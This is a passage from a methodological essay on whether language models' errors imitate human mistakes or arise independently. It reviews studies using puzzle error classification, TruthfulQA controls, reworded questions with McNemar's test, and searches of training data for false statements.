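Similar proportions of error types did not make errors harder to tell apart. Across all 400 puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort made each type of error in almost the same proportion as people did. Wrong-attribute errors made up 46% of its reproduced errors and 45% of people's, and 23% of its errors were unclassifiable, compared with 22% of people's. Yet the classifiers separated its errors from people's better than they separated the two stronger versions' errors from people's.

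The classifiers may also have picked up a difference in editing. Gemini 3 Pro edited the programs for people's errors on these puzzles, but it was no longer available when the researchers worked on the models' errors, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which may edit differently. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it should affect every version of the models, yet the classifiers could barely separate the two strongest versions' errors from people's.

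People and models also found different puzzles difficult. Across the 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with each other ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Some of the agreement between models arises because three of the four versions are GPT-OSS-120B.

The human success rates are noisy because only about 12 people attempted each puzzle. But the spread of those rates in *H-ARC* implies that the success rates of two such groups would have a correlation of about 0.7, so noise accounts for only part of the gap between people and models.

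### Resemblance that the method creates

The method keeps only errors that a few edits to a correct program can reproduce, so some resemblance between people's errors and models' errors is built in. It leaves out about half of people's errors and 37% to 49% of the models', and the errors left out could be completely different for people and models. The edits also replace lines without adding any, so the method will tend to miss rules that are more complicated than the correct one, whether a person or a model followed them.

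The comparison with correct grids does not fully correct for this, because a program can drop a necessary step only if it produces a wrong grid. Even arbitrary errors might therefore look like simplifications. A better baseline would apply the method to wrong grids that neither people nor models had produced.

The method can reproduce many of a solver's errors even when the solver does not err like people. It reproduced the largest share for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, whose errors were the easiest for the classifiers to separate from people's.

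The wrong-attribute category is also broad. If a person coloured the rightmost shape red and a model coloured the largest one red, both errors would belong to it, although the grids would differ. LeGris and colleagues do not report how often people and models built the same wrong grid for the same puzzle, which would be the closest equivalent to choosing the same distractor. They also created 148 errors of known types by altering correct programs, and their sorting procedure recovered the intended type for at most 76% of them.

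Errors that do match may be convergent, because the puzzles can lead any solver to the same wrong rule. Someone who looks at only the first two examples of the coloured-shapes puzzle could conclude that the rightmost shape turns red without having seen another person make that mistake. Of people's wrong rules that fitted only some of a puzzle's examples, across the 400 puzzles, 41% fitted just the first one or more and 17% just the last one or more. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules also fitted just the early examples more often than just the late ones at every level of effort, though on the 56 shared puzzles this was true only at high effort. LeGris and colleagues note that puzzle designers may put simpler examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later exception would fit the early examples whether a person or a model used it.

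The effort settings give more direct evidence about where the errors come from. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned less, its wrong rules became simpler and fitted fewer of the examples. The model had the same training at every setting, so a difference in training text cannot explain that change. The researchers suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that seems good enough when finding a better one would take more effort. If so, the shared tendency would be convergent, although training text could still influence which simple rules a model tries first.

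### Programming errors made on request

Computer programs are another kind of open-ended answer, and large collections of students' faulty programs are available to compare with models'. Many studies, however, ask the model to make mistakes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for wrong solutions to 37 introductory Java problems. Each solution had to compile and contain exactly one logical error. They compared the results with 74,080 distinct wrong programs written by students.

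One study measured how many changes it would take to turn each model's program into the most similar student program. The average was 16 to 25 changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and 81 to 101 for GPT-5, depending on the prompt. But this distance only shows whether some student wrote something similar, so a model could score well by repeating one student's unusual mistake.

Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs, 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by students, without knowing who had written each one. They mistook 84% of Claude's programs for students' work. Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the judges correctly identified the students' programs, so judges who attributed nearly everything to students would have produced a similar figure.

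Claude's errors were convincing individually, but their distribution differed from that of the students' errors. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong test in an if-statement, made up 46% of Claude's errors but 25% of students'. Only 7% of Claude's errors fitted none of the named categories, compared with 28% of students'. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.34, so roughly a third of Claude's errors would have to change category to match the students' distribution. Part of the difference arises because Claude was told to include exactly one error, while some students' programs contained several.

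A model may also need to be told what students get wrong. In *Synthetic Students* (2024), syntax errors were the students' most common type of bug. They made up 33% of the students' bugs but only 5% of the bugs GPT-4 produced without guidance. That share rose to 14% when the prompt described common bugs and to 18% when it also gave their frequencies. Like predictions of students' answers, bugs made on request do not show which mistakes a model makes when it is trying to write correct code.

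### Programming errors that models make while trying to be correct

Studies of models' unintended bugs have reached different conclusions. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found common mistakes shared by human-written code and code from OpenAI's Codex, and another that identified ten bug patterns different from those in human code. The second study, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), includes missing corner cases among its patterns. People also miss corner cases, so a list of models' bugs is of little use for comparison unless someone sorts people's bugs the same way.

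Different tools can also give the same defect different names. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) therefore translates the warnings from tools for several programming languages into a common set of defect types before comparing human and model code.

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and model errors on programming contest problems, which they collected before any solutions appeared online. Medallists from international programming contests examined 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. Matching on rating matters because weaker and stronger programmers tend to make different mistakes.

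o3-mini's submissions had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the contestants' submissions, but 25 fewer in implementing that logic. Only the contestants made errors in setting initial values or in the format of input and output. If o3-mini had learned to reproduce contestants' bugs in the proportions in which people make them, it should have made some of these errors too. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models are good at standard routines because correct versions appear word for word in their training data.

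Part of the difference may arise because contestants could run their programs on the sample inputs before submitting them, and o3-mini could not. The model failed on those samples in 45 more cases than the contestants did. Some of its 34 extra algorithm errors may therefore be mistakes that people also make but catch and fix before submitting. Letting the model run its code too, or collecting contestants' first drafts, would make the comparison fairer.

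## Evidence from rewording the question

Counterfactual rewording tests what an error depends on, which a wrong answer to a single version of a question does not show. A researcher changes one feature of the question and checks whether the error persists, disappears or changes. This can separate an error that depends on particular words from one that appears whenever a question contains the same trap.

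### Four changes to a question

The table gives an example of each change and what the result would suggest.

| Change | Example | If the error stays | If the error goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new words | "What happens if you smash a mirror?" becomes "If someone smashes a mirror, what happens?" | It depends on the meaning of the question | It depended on the wording, because the model had memorised an answer or misread a word |
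| Same trap, new content | 1/4 + 1/3 becomes 2/5 + 1/6 | The model has a general habit, either copied or convergent | The model had memorised the answer to the original |
| Same words, trap removed | In the Monty Hall problem, the doors become transparent | The model recognises the puzzle and repeats a familiar answer | The trap was causing the error |
| Misconception replaced by a neutral fact | "Where did fortune cookies originate?" becomes "Where did chocolate chip cookies originate?" | The form of the question misleads the model | The subject of the question was causing the error |

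The changes researchers can make depend on the question. Adding numerators and denominators is a rule that a model can apply to any pair of fractions. The belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is only about mirrors, so a question about walking under ladders would test a different belief. For factual misconceptions, researchers therefore rely mostly on new wording and neutral facts.

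People should answer the reworded questions too, because a change that looks trivial may change their answers as well. In one of Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, replacing coffee with stew led almost everyone to answer wrongly. A model whose answers shifted in the same way would be no more sensitive to wording than people are.

### Matched controls in TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues made matched controls for TruthfulQA by changing one to three words in a question so that it kept its form but asked about simple trivia or common sense. On the original questions, the largest GPT-3 model answered that fortune cookies originated in China, that broomsticks can be used for flying, and that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck. On the controls, it answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States, that mops can be used to clean floors, and that it had no comment on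 crossing paths with a white cat.

Truthfulness on the controls rose with size in all four model families, while on the original questions it generally fell, for example from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20% for the largest. If the form of the questions had misled the larger models, they should have done badly on the controls as well.

This fall is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. About 73% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers were informative, compared with 98% of the largest model's. Among the informative answers, about 20% of the smallest model's and 19% of the largest model's were true. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the shares were 19% for the smallest model and 20% for the largest. So the larger models were less truthful mainly because they gave informative answers to questions where the smaller models had not.

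The larger models' false answers may still have been mostly popular myths and the smaller models' mostly nonsense, as the mirror example suggests. Lin and colleagues do not report what share of each model's false answers repeated a known misconception.

The way TruthfulQA chose its questions also exaggerated the drop in truthfulness with model size. It produced 437 of its 817 questions by dropping candidates that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, and added the other 380 without this check. On the unfiltered questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.28 for the largest. On the filtered questions, the paper's figures imply a fall from about 0.29 to 0.14. The filtering did not create the whole trend, since the scores of the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the filtering, also fell on the unfiltered questions,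 from 0.38 to 0.29.

### Paraphrases and "semantic" weaknesses

Lin and colleagues used a program to paraphrase the questions, then filtered and edited the results to preserve the meaning. The models' truthfulness barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-3 answered three seconds both when asked how long a goldfish's memory is and when asked how long a goldfish remembers something.

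A GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had trained to judge truthfulness scored these answers. It agreed with human judges 90% to 96% of the time on the original questions, so it was probably accurate enough for this purpose. But it judged only whether an answer was true. A copied misconception should produce the same falsehood after rewording, and two different falsehoods can receive equally low scores. For example, GPT-3 gave two different false answers when asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation. It suggested stocks, bonds and real estate in response to the original question, and after the paraphrase it answered that gold and silver were sure to beat inflation.

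Lin and colleagues found it harder to rule out "semantic" weaknesses, which depend on what a question is about. Matched controls cannot detect these weaknesses, because a control changes the subject along with the misconception.

Some of their own examples may involve such a weakness. GPT-3 answered that a monkey's paw is a talisman that grants wishes and that foxes should not eat grapes because they are too sour. Hardly anyone believes either claim. The wishes come from a short story and the sour grapes from a fable, and GPT-3 seems to have treated fiction as fact. It also answered yes when asked whether it was a human, which would be true if a person had written it.

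All these answers could count as imitative falsehoods in Lin and colleagues' sense, because they are likely continuations of the training text. But that text need not have contained a human error. A matched control can show that a question's subject leads the model to give a false answer, but not that the model copied the answer from people who were mistaken.

In TruthfulQA's human comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of the answers were true. This shows that a careful person can answer most of the questions correctly, but it doesn't measure how many people hold each misconception or which false answer they would give.

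The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions. Models with further training or web search soon did better, although still much worse than the human participant. Among the largest newer models, truthfulness rose with size again. One of them, from Anthropic, had been trained to answer as if it had been given a prompt for honest and helpful answers. Without that training, its larger versions were still less truthful than its smaller ones. The trend therefore depended on how developers trained a model after it had learned to predict text, which fits the idea that the false answers came from that text.

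Current chatbots all go through such further training. The test's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a high score today could mean either that a model avoids misconceptions or that it has seen the answers.

### Paired questions and McNemar's test

Rewording can also show whether a model's success depends on familiar words. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Peek into Token Bias* with the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. People tend to judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

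To measure token bias, Jiang and colleagues checked whether changing words without changing the logic shifted a model's answers in a predictable direction. They gave models pairs of problems, an original and an altered version, and counted two kinds of pair:

- n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which the model is right only on the original
- n₂₁ is the number of pairs in which the model is right only on the altered version

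Pairs in which the model is right both times, or wrong both times, do not show which version is easier, so the test ignores them. If the change makes no difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) ÷ √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

If the change made no difference, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. In one experiment, models saw a worked example before each of 500 problems, either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo answered 110 problems correctly only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example, so z = (13 − 110) ÷ √123 = −8.7. Its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower with the Bob example.

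Jiang and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of their results.

| Change | Pairs | Model | Right only on original (n₁₂) | Right only on altered version (n₂₁) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting detail becomes an irrelevant one | 400 | GPT-4o | 5 | 360 | 18.6 |
| The same, after three worked examples | 400 | GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Linda example becomes Bob example | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | −8.7 |
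| The same | 500 | GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Celebrity's name becomes an ordinary one | 100 | Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 24 | 3.3 |
| "All" and "some" become other expressions | 200 | Mistral Large | 48 | 0 | −6.9 |
| Reputable source added to each claim | 200 | GPT-4o | 63 | 2 | −7.6 |
| The same | 200 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 49 | 7.0 |

### Which words were irrelevant?

Removing the tempting detail had the largest effect. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. In the original, the model must decide whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation organisations. The altered version replaces taking part in these organisations with learning to play the ukulele. Without worked examples, GPT-4o got at most 10% of the originals right and at least 90% of the altered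 versions. The altered versions were significantly easier in 51 of the 54 combinations of nine models and six prompting methods.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reason, since the logic is the same in both versions. But it also makes the models look more like people, who commit the fallacy because the added detail fits the description. The ukulele does not fit it. If GPT-4o had simply preferred longer options, it would have made the mistake in both versions. The result therefore suggests that the error is either imitative or convergent, but does not show which.

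Replacing a celebrity with an unknown person may also make the wrong answer less tempting. One problem asks whether Taylor Swift's first show on a new tour is more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop and be followed by sales of over a million tickets. Those sales seem likely for Taylor Swift but not for an unknown person named Lauren, so people might find the Lauren version easier too. The evidence for this effect is also weaker than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They write that they reject every hypothesis of no effect, but they found a significant effect in only 19 of 54 cases.

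The Linda and Bob comparison seems closer to a test of irrelevant words, and the effect was significant in 16 of 18 cases. However, the two examples differ in more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist with a different biography and job, and the correct option comes first in the Linda problem but second in the Bob problem. The researchers' description of how they built the test problems puts the correct option first in four of the five types. Unless they shuffled the options afterwards, a model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would do better after Linda, even if the name had no effect. Changing only the name in the Linda problem would show whether the name matters.

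The experiment with "all" and "some" used arguments such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." The altered version dropped "all" and replaced "some" with "a subset of". Every argument had the same invalid form, so the correct answer was always no. Any change that made a model more likely to answer yes would therefore lower its accuracy, even if it didn't affect the model's reasoning. The rewording had a significant effect in 23 of 54 cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet tended to do better with the new wording.

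When the invalid argument attributed its claims to reputable organisations such as Bloomberg and MIT, GPT-4o accepted it more often, while Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 accepted it less often. If the models had copied a human tendency to trust reputable sources, all of them should have accepted it more often. The differences suggest that at least some of these shifts are model-specific.

Jiang and colleagues also told models that the question was a "Linda Problem" and named the fallacy it tests. GPT-4 Turbo answered 386 of 800 problems correctly only with this hint, and 8 only without it. It had apparently learned from its training text how to avoid the fallacy, but often did not do so unless the prompt named it. A model can therefore have learned both a human mistake and its correction, and the wording of the question may determine which it uses.

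### Rewording questions about probability

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested newer models on reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Its 14,320 questions follow a few patterns. In one question, the model reads that Savir will probably go to a party and has to say whether he might be there. The researchers varied the names, the activity and the form of the question, but aimed to keep the logic the same.

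They first checked whether each of their 29 models favoured yes or no. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and on those whose correct answer is no, and took the lower figure as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

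A bias towards yes can look like a human fallacy. Some of the questions state that two events are each probable and ask whether it is probable that both will happen. This does not follow, since two events that each have a 60% chance may have only a 36% chance of both occurring. Gemma 3 1B accepted the inference every time when the question was in the positive form. But it also usually answered yes when asked whether a valid conclusion was false, so we can infer little from its answers about how it handles conjunctions or whether it learned the fallacy from people.

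Changing the names or the activity made little difference to most models. Accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 percentage points across five activities. For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy with every group of names was within 4.7 points of accuracy on a version that used X and Y. Rewording the negative in the question had a much larger effect. The table compares questions that use "incorrect" or "invalid" with questions that use "not correct" or "not valid".

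| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | Yes answers, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Yes answers, "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
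| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 82.7% | 88.2% |

English speakers may also respond in this way, which looks like severe token bias. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" often means "Savir might be at the party, isn't that right?" Someone who agrees would answer yes, which Hasan and colleagues would mark wrong. They acknowledge that the question is ambiguous, but they did not test it on people. If most people also answered yes, the stronger models would have learned how people use the phrase, and the scoring would be wrong.

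A change of content can also remove the trap by accident. Hasan and colleagues wrote two versions of the conjunction problem. In the first, two people will each probably be at a party. In the second, Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. Qwen3 14B correctly rejected the inference every time in the first version but only 4% of the time in the second. Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96% to 56%, while Opus 4.7 rejected the inference nearly every time in both versions.

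The two versions have the same logical form, but if Savir is giving his presentation at the event, he cannot give it without attending. In that case, the chance that he does both equals the chance that he gives the presentation. Since the presentation is already probable, "yes" is a sensible answer. Models that changed their answers may have been using ordinary knowledge about events, as a person would. Testing the same trap with new content requires two events that are no more closely linked than the originals.

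The models gave these answers without much reasoning. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning or set it to its lowest level where they could, and counted only the first word of the answer. The same models might handle the awkward negatives better if they worked out what the question meant before answering.

### One word in a physics question

On question 1 of the relativity test, one word caused most of GPT-5.2's errors. The Italian original uses "solidale al corpo", which describes something fixed to a body and moving with it. The English translation that Tufino and colleagues first gave the models used "comoving". GPT-5.2 answered wrongly in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got the question right. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 80% of runs. The two Gemini models were right every time with either word.

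Tufino and colleagues explain that "comoving" has a specialised meaning in some treatments of special relativity, and that GPT-5.2 interpreted it in that sense. The model had probably learned this meaning from correct physics texts and applied it to the wrong kind of problem, rather than repeating a student misconception about motion. If the researchers had tested only the first translation, they might have concluded that GPT-5.2 did not understand a simple idea that most students understand.

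Even so, the comparison with students is not quite fair. The students were at the University of Trento and presumably answered the question in Italian, so they would not have seen the word "comoving". English-speaking physicists who know the technical term might make the same mistake as GPT-5.2. Researchers would have to give both English versions to people to find out whether the error is peculiar to the model.

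In the 20% of runs that were still wrong after the rewording, GPT-5.2 always chose the students' most common wrong answer. Turning on its reasoning mode cut these errors to 3% of runs at the medium setting and 7% at the high setting. Rewording removed an error that came from the translation and left a much less frequent one that may resemble the students' error, but six wrong answers from one model on one question are too few to establish the resemblance.

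### Familiar answers to altered puzzles

A model can also go wrong by giving the correct answer to a different question. Suppose the doors in the Monty Hall problem are transparent and the contestant has already picked the one with the car. The contestant should stay, so a model that recommends switching is repeating the right answer to the famous version.

Jiang and colleagues altered a well-known puzzle. In the usual version, the task is to find the fastest three of 25 horses in as few races as possible, with up to five horses per race and no stopwatch. The answer is seven races. They changed the horses to other animals, such as bunnies, and in some versions also changed the numbers, for example to 36 animals racing six at a time. GPT-4 and Claude solved significantly fewer of the altered puzzles.

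Changing horses to bunnies should make no difference to someone who can work out the answer, so its effect on the models suggests that they succeeded partly by recognising the puzzle. The effect of changing the numbers is harder to interpret because the calculation also changes. With 36 animals, the usual method takes eight races. A model that still answered seven would probably be repeating the famous answer, whereas one that answered nine might have made a mistake while trying to solve the new puzzle. Jiang and colleagues report whether the models answered correctly, but not which wrong answers they gave.

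Tomer Ullman's *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) tried a similar idea with pictures that resemble famous visual illusions but are not illusions. In one type, two circles that look different in size really are different in size. Many models still described such pictures as illusions. They seem to have matched the picture to the familiar illusion and repeated what people usually write about it, instead of comparing the circles.

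These errors are hard to classify. The training text contains the right answer to the original puzzle or picture, so there may be no human error to copy. If people would not make the same mistake, the error is model-specific, even though the words of the answer came from people.

But people can also miss a change to a familiar question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although Noah took the animals in the story. A model that answers two may have learned to overlook the wrong name, or it may have matched the question to the story as people do. Researchers therefore need to collect human answers to altered riddles, as they do for any other question.

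### When an error goes and when it stays

An error that disappears after rewording did not necessarily come from memorised text. In the "comoving" example, GPT-5.2's error disappeared because the new word was clearer. Rewording may also remove the question's trap, as in the problem about Kai and the ukulele, and then a convergent error would disappear too.

Some errors would disappear even if the researcher changed nothing, because a model's answers vary between runs. Paired counts help because this random variation creates about as many new errors as it removes, so it does not by itself shift McNemar's z in either direction. A researcher who rewords only the questions a model got wrong will count the errors that disappear but miss the new ones.

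An error that survives rewording may still be a copied answer. People have stated the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory in many ways, so a model could learn to repeat it for almost any wording of the question. If an error survives a paraphrase, that shows only that the model did not depend on one exact sentence. An error that survives a change of numbers is stronger evidence of a habit, because the model has to produce a new wrong answer, such as 3/11 for 2/5 + 1/6. Researchers also need to rule out a simple preference for yes, for longer options or for a particular letter, since these preferences survive most changes of content.

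People must answer the same questions before either result can separate a copied habit from a convergent error. Suppose pupils and a model both add the numerators and denominators of 1/4 + 1/3 and answer 2/7. A researcher then asks what fraction of an hour is left after someone uses a quarter of an hour and then a third of an hour. A solver that makes the same mistake would answer 5/7 instead of 5/12. If the pupils kept making the mistake but the model stopped, the model's error probably depended on cues that accompany the mistake in school exercises, which would suggest a copied habit. If the pupils stopped, for instance because they converted the fractions to minutes, but the model continued, the two errors would depend on different features of the task, and convergence would be less likely.

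If pupils and the model both kept making the error after the rewording, or both stopped, the experiment would not distinguish copying from convergence. We would expect either result if the task misled pupils and the model separately, but also if the model had learned from pupils' work the error and when pupils make it.

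## Evidence from the training data

Rewording a question often doesn't show whether a model copied a mistake or reached it independently. If the model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the mistake. They can also add a mistake to a model's training text and see whether the model starts to make it.

### Counting the error and the truth

A frequency check compares how often the training text states an error with how often it states the truth:

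1. Choose many questions on which people often give a particular wrong answer, and a model whose training text anyone can search.
2. For each question, write down strings that state the error and strings that state the truth, such as "1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7" and "1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12".
3. Count both in the training text.
4. Combine the counts into a score, log₁₀[(E + 1) ÷ (T + 1)], where E is the count for the error and T is the count for the truth. Adding 1 avoids trouble when a count is zero.
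5. Test whether the model gives the wrong answer more often on questions with higher scores.

If the text contains the 2/7 version 30 times and the 7/12 version 300 times, the score is about −1. If there were still 300 correct versions but no wrong ones, the score would be about −2.5. A model that copies answers should make the mistake more often in the first case. Sums also differ in difficulty, so the check needs many questions.

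Searching for these strings can only find a copied answer. To look for a copied habit, a researcher would have to find all fraction sums in the text, whatever their numbers, and count how many stated answers come from adding the numerators and denominators separately.

An error can also take several forms, and counting only one of them overstates the correct answer's advantage. Suppose half the statements in a text are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The correct answer is ten times as common as any single wrong one, but a model that follows these frequencies will be wrong half the time. Krestnikov found a similar effect in models of 3.5 million parameters. When one false rule produced all the errors, the models preferred the correct solution to a wrong one in 47% of pairs. With ten false rules, they did so in 90% of pairs. But when he compared the correct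 solution with all the wrong ones together, its share of the probability did not rise (48% with one rule and 39% with ten).

### Search tools

Counting strings in so much text requires an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that counts word sequences of any length in a trillion tokens of text. Its index sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it. This groups all the copies of a phrase together, so the engine can count them without reading the whole text. OLMoTrace, a later tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a model's answer and finds passages that also occur word for word in the training text of the institute's OLMo models.

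Both tools match exact strings. A search for "1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7" would miss "a quarter plus a third is two sevenths", and it could miss the same sum with different spacing. A match shows that the words were in the training text, but not that they caused the model's answer.

In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers occurred in a public collection of training text and found that models trained on it did arithmetic more accurately with the more common numbers. This does not show that the errors on rarer numbers were copied from human mistakes in the text.

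### Tracing invented packages and meetings

*HALoGEN* (2025) is closer to what a frequency check needs, because it searches the training text for the false statements themselves. It sorts errors into three types. In Type A, the training text contained the correct fact. In Type B, it contained the false statement, or one that becomes false out of context. In Type C, it contained neither. An error can be both Type A and Type B if the text contained both.

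When models write programs, they sometimes import software packages that do not exist. Across eight models, between 38% and 72% of these package names occurred in the text that the researchers searched. But when the researchers read some of the matching documents, they found that many of the names made sense in context. A name might refer, for example, to a file in the programmer's own project or to a package no longer in use. The models' errors may well have come from the training text, where the names were not mistakes.

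The percentages are also hard to interpret. Only OLMo had public training data, and it had the lowest share of names found, 28 of 73. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections that might resemble the models' training data. Some names, such as "my_class" and "container", would probably occur in any large collection of web pages. *HALoGEN* does not give a chance baseline, which would require searching for plausible names that no model had invented. It also records only whether a name occurs, not how often.

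Results were much clearer on a different task, in which the researchers asked models to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lifetimes did not overlap. They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models. The two names rarely occurred in the same document, and a document containing both need not describe a meeting, so the models had probably not copied the stories. A more likely cause is the prompt, which presented the meeting as a fact.

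Models also named the wrong university for American senators, although the training data often contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. The researchers used a stricter test for Type B errors here, requiring that the senator and the wrong university occur together and that a sample of ten documents support the false claim. This test is better than counting names because it depends on the documents' content.

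### Options that are common to begin with

A model may choose a wrong option because the term is common in its training data, even if nobody has ever given it as the answer. Paris appears in far more text than most capitals, so a model might choose it too often regardless of the question.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how common the options on science tests are. They compared meanings instead of counting strings, using a program that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, they searched a large collection using only the options, not the question itself, and retrieved the five most similar passages. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option's prevalence was its share of the five passages.

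On four-option questions with wrong options written by people, choosing the option most common in Wikipedia gave the right answer 27% to 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Including the question in the search raised this to between 38% and 69%. In a broader collection that included news articles and forum threads, the correct answers were not consistently more common than the wrong options.

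The study by Zotos and colleagues shows why researchers who check frequency should count the bare term as well as the claim. If a model wrongly answers "Paris", they need to know whether the frequency of that claim in texts predicts the error better than the frequency of the word "Paris" does. The study does not show that common distractors attract models, because it did not cover which wrong options models choose.

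Searching by meaning partly solves the paraphrase problem, since it can match "flu" with "influenza". But it may also treat a passage that refutes a misconception as very similar to one that states it.

### What a count mixes together

Searches for exact strings have the same problem of counting refutations as errors. A teacher's guide that warns against writing 1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7 adds one to the count for that error. A researcher can read a sample of the matches and separate those that assert the error from those that correct it. It is still unclear how to count the corrections, because training on the guide also trains a model to predict the wrong sum. Newer collections of text also contain errors written by other models, and a count does not separate these from human errors.

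People also do not write down everything they know. Zotos and colleagues cite a finding that "green banana" occurs much more often in books than "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's usual colour. An obvious truth may therefore appear less often in training data than a misconception that people like to discuss.

The most serious difficulty is that common errors also tend to be intuitive, so their frequency could predict a model's errors even if the model copied nothing. Studdiford and Lupyan's controls for common word sequences do not solve this.

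A better comparison would use questions that people get wrong equally often but whose errors differ in how often they appear in text. Suppose 30% of pupils make the same mistake on two kinds of fraction sum, but the mistake is common in online homework forums for only one kind. If the model makes the mistake more often on that kind, copying becomes a more likely explanation. The comparison requires human answers and access to the training text, which is not available for the closed models that most people use.

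### Errors without any false text

A search may also find nothing because there is no false text to find, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss. Suppose a training text contains ten true statements about birthdays. Four are about Ann, three are about Ben, and Cal, Dee and Eve have one each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people whom the text mentions only once, which here is 0.3.

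An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to predict a 30% chance that the next statement will concern someone new. The model has learned from the text that people have birthdays and that writers state them, but it cannot work out a new person's birthday. If it gives a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

For a text with N such statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

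error rate ≥ sr − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. As before, δ measures miscalibration.

Ten statements are far too few for the formula to give a useful bound. Even with 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is below zero. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. The model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, even though every statement it learned from was true. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

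A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about anyone not mentioned in its training text. But that answer would then appear more often in its output than in the training text, which would make δ large. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies this trade-off in experiments, where researchers can control how often each fact appears in the training data.

The frequency check can mistake a model's own errors for copied ones, because its score rises when the truth is rare as well as when the error is common, and a rare truth can cause errors without any copying. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can become more probable than the correct one when correct facts are rare or the text expresses them inconsistently. A researcher should therefore compare questions whose correct answers are about equally common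 and check whether the model errs more often when the false statement is more common. The specific wrong answers are also evidence, because a model that doesn't know people's birthdays should give different wrong dates for different people, with no tendency to match the mistakes in the training text.

According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer about a well-documented fact, too little exposure to that fact is a poor explanation, and it is more worthwhile to search the training data for false statements that make the same error.

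### Teaching a model pupils' mistakes

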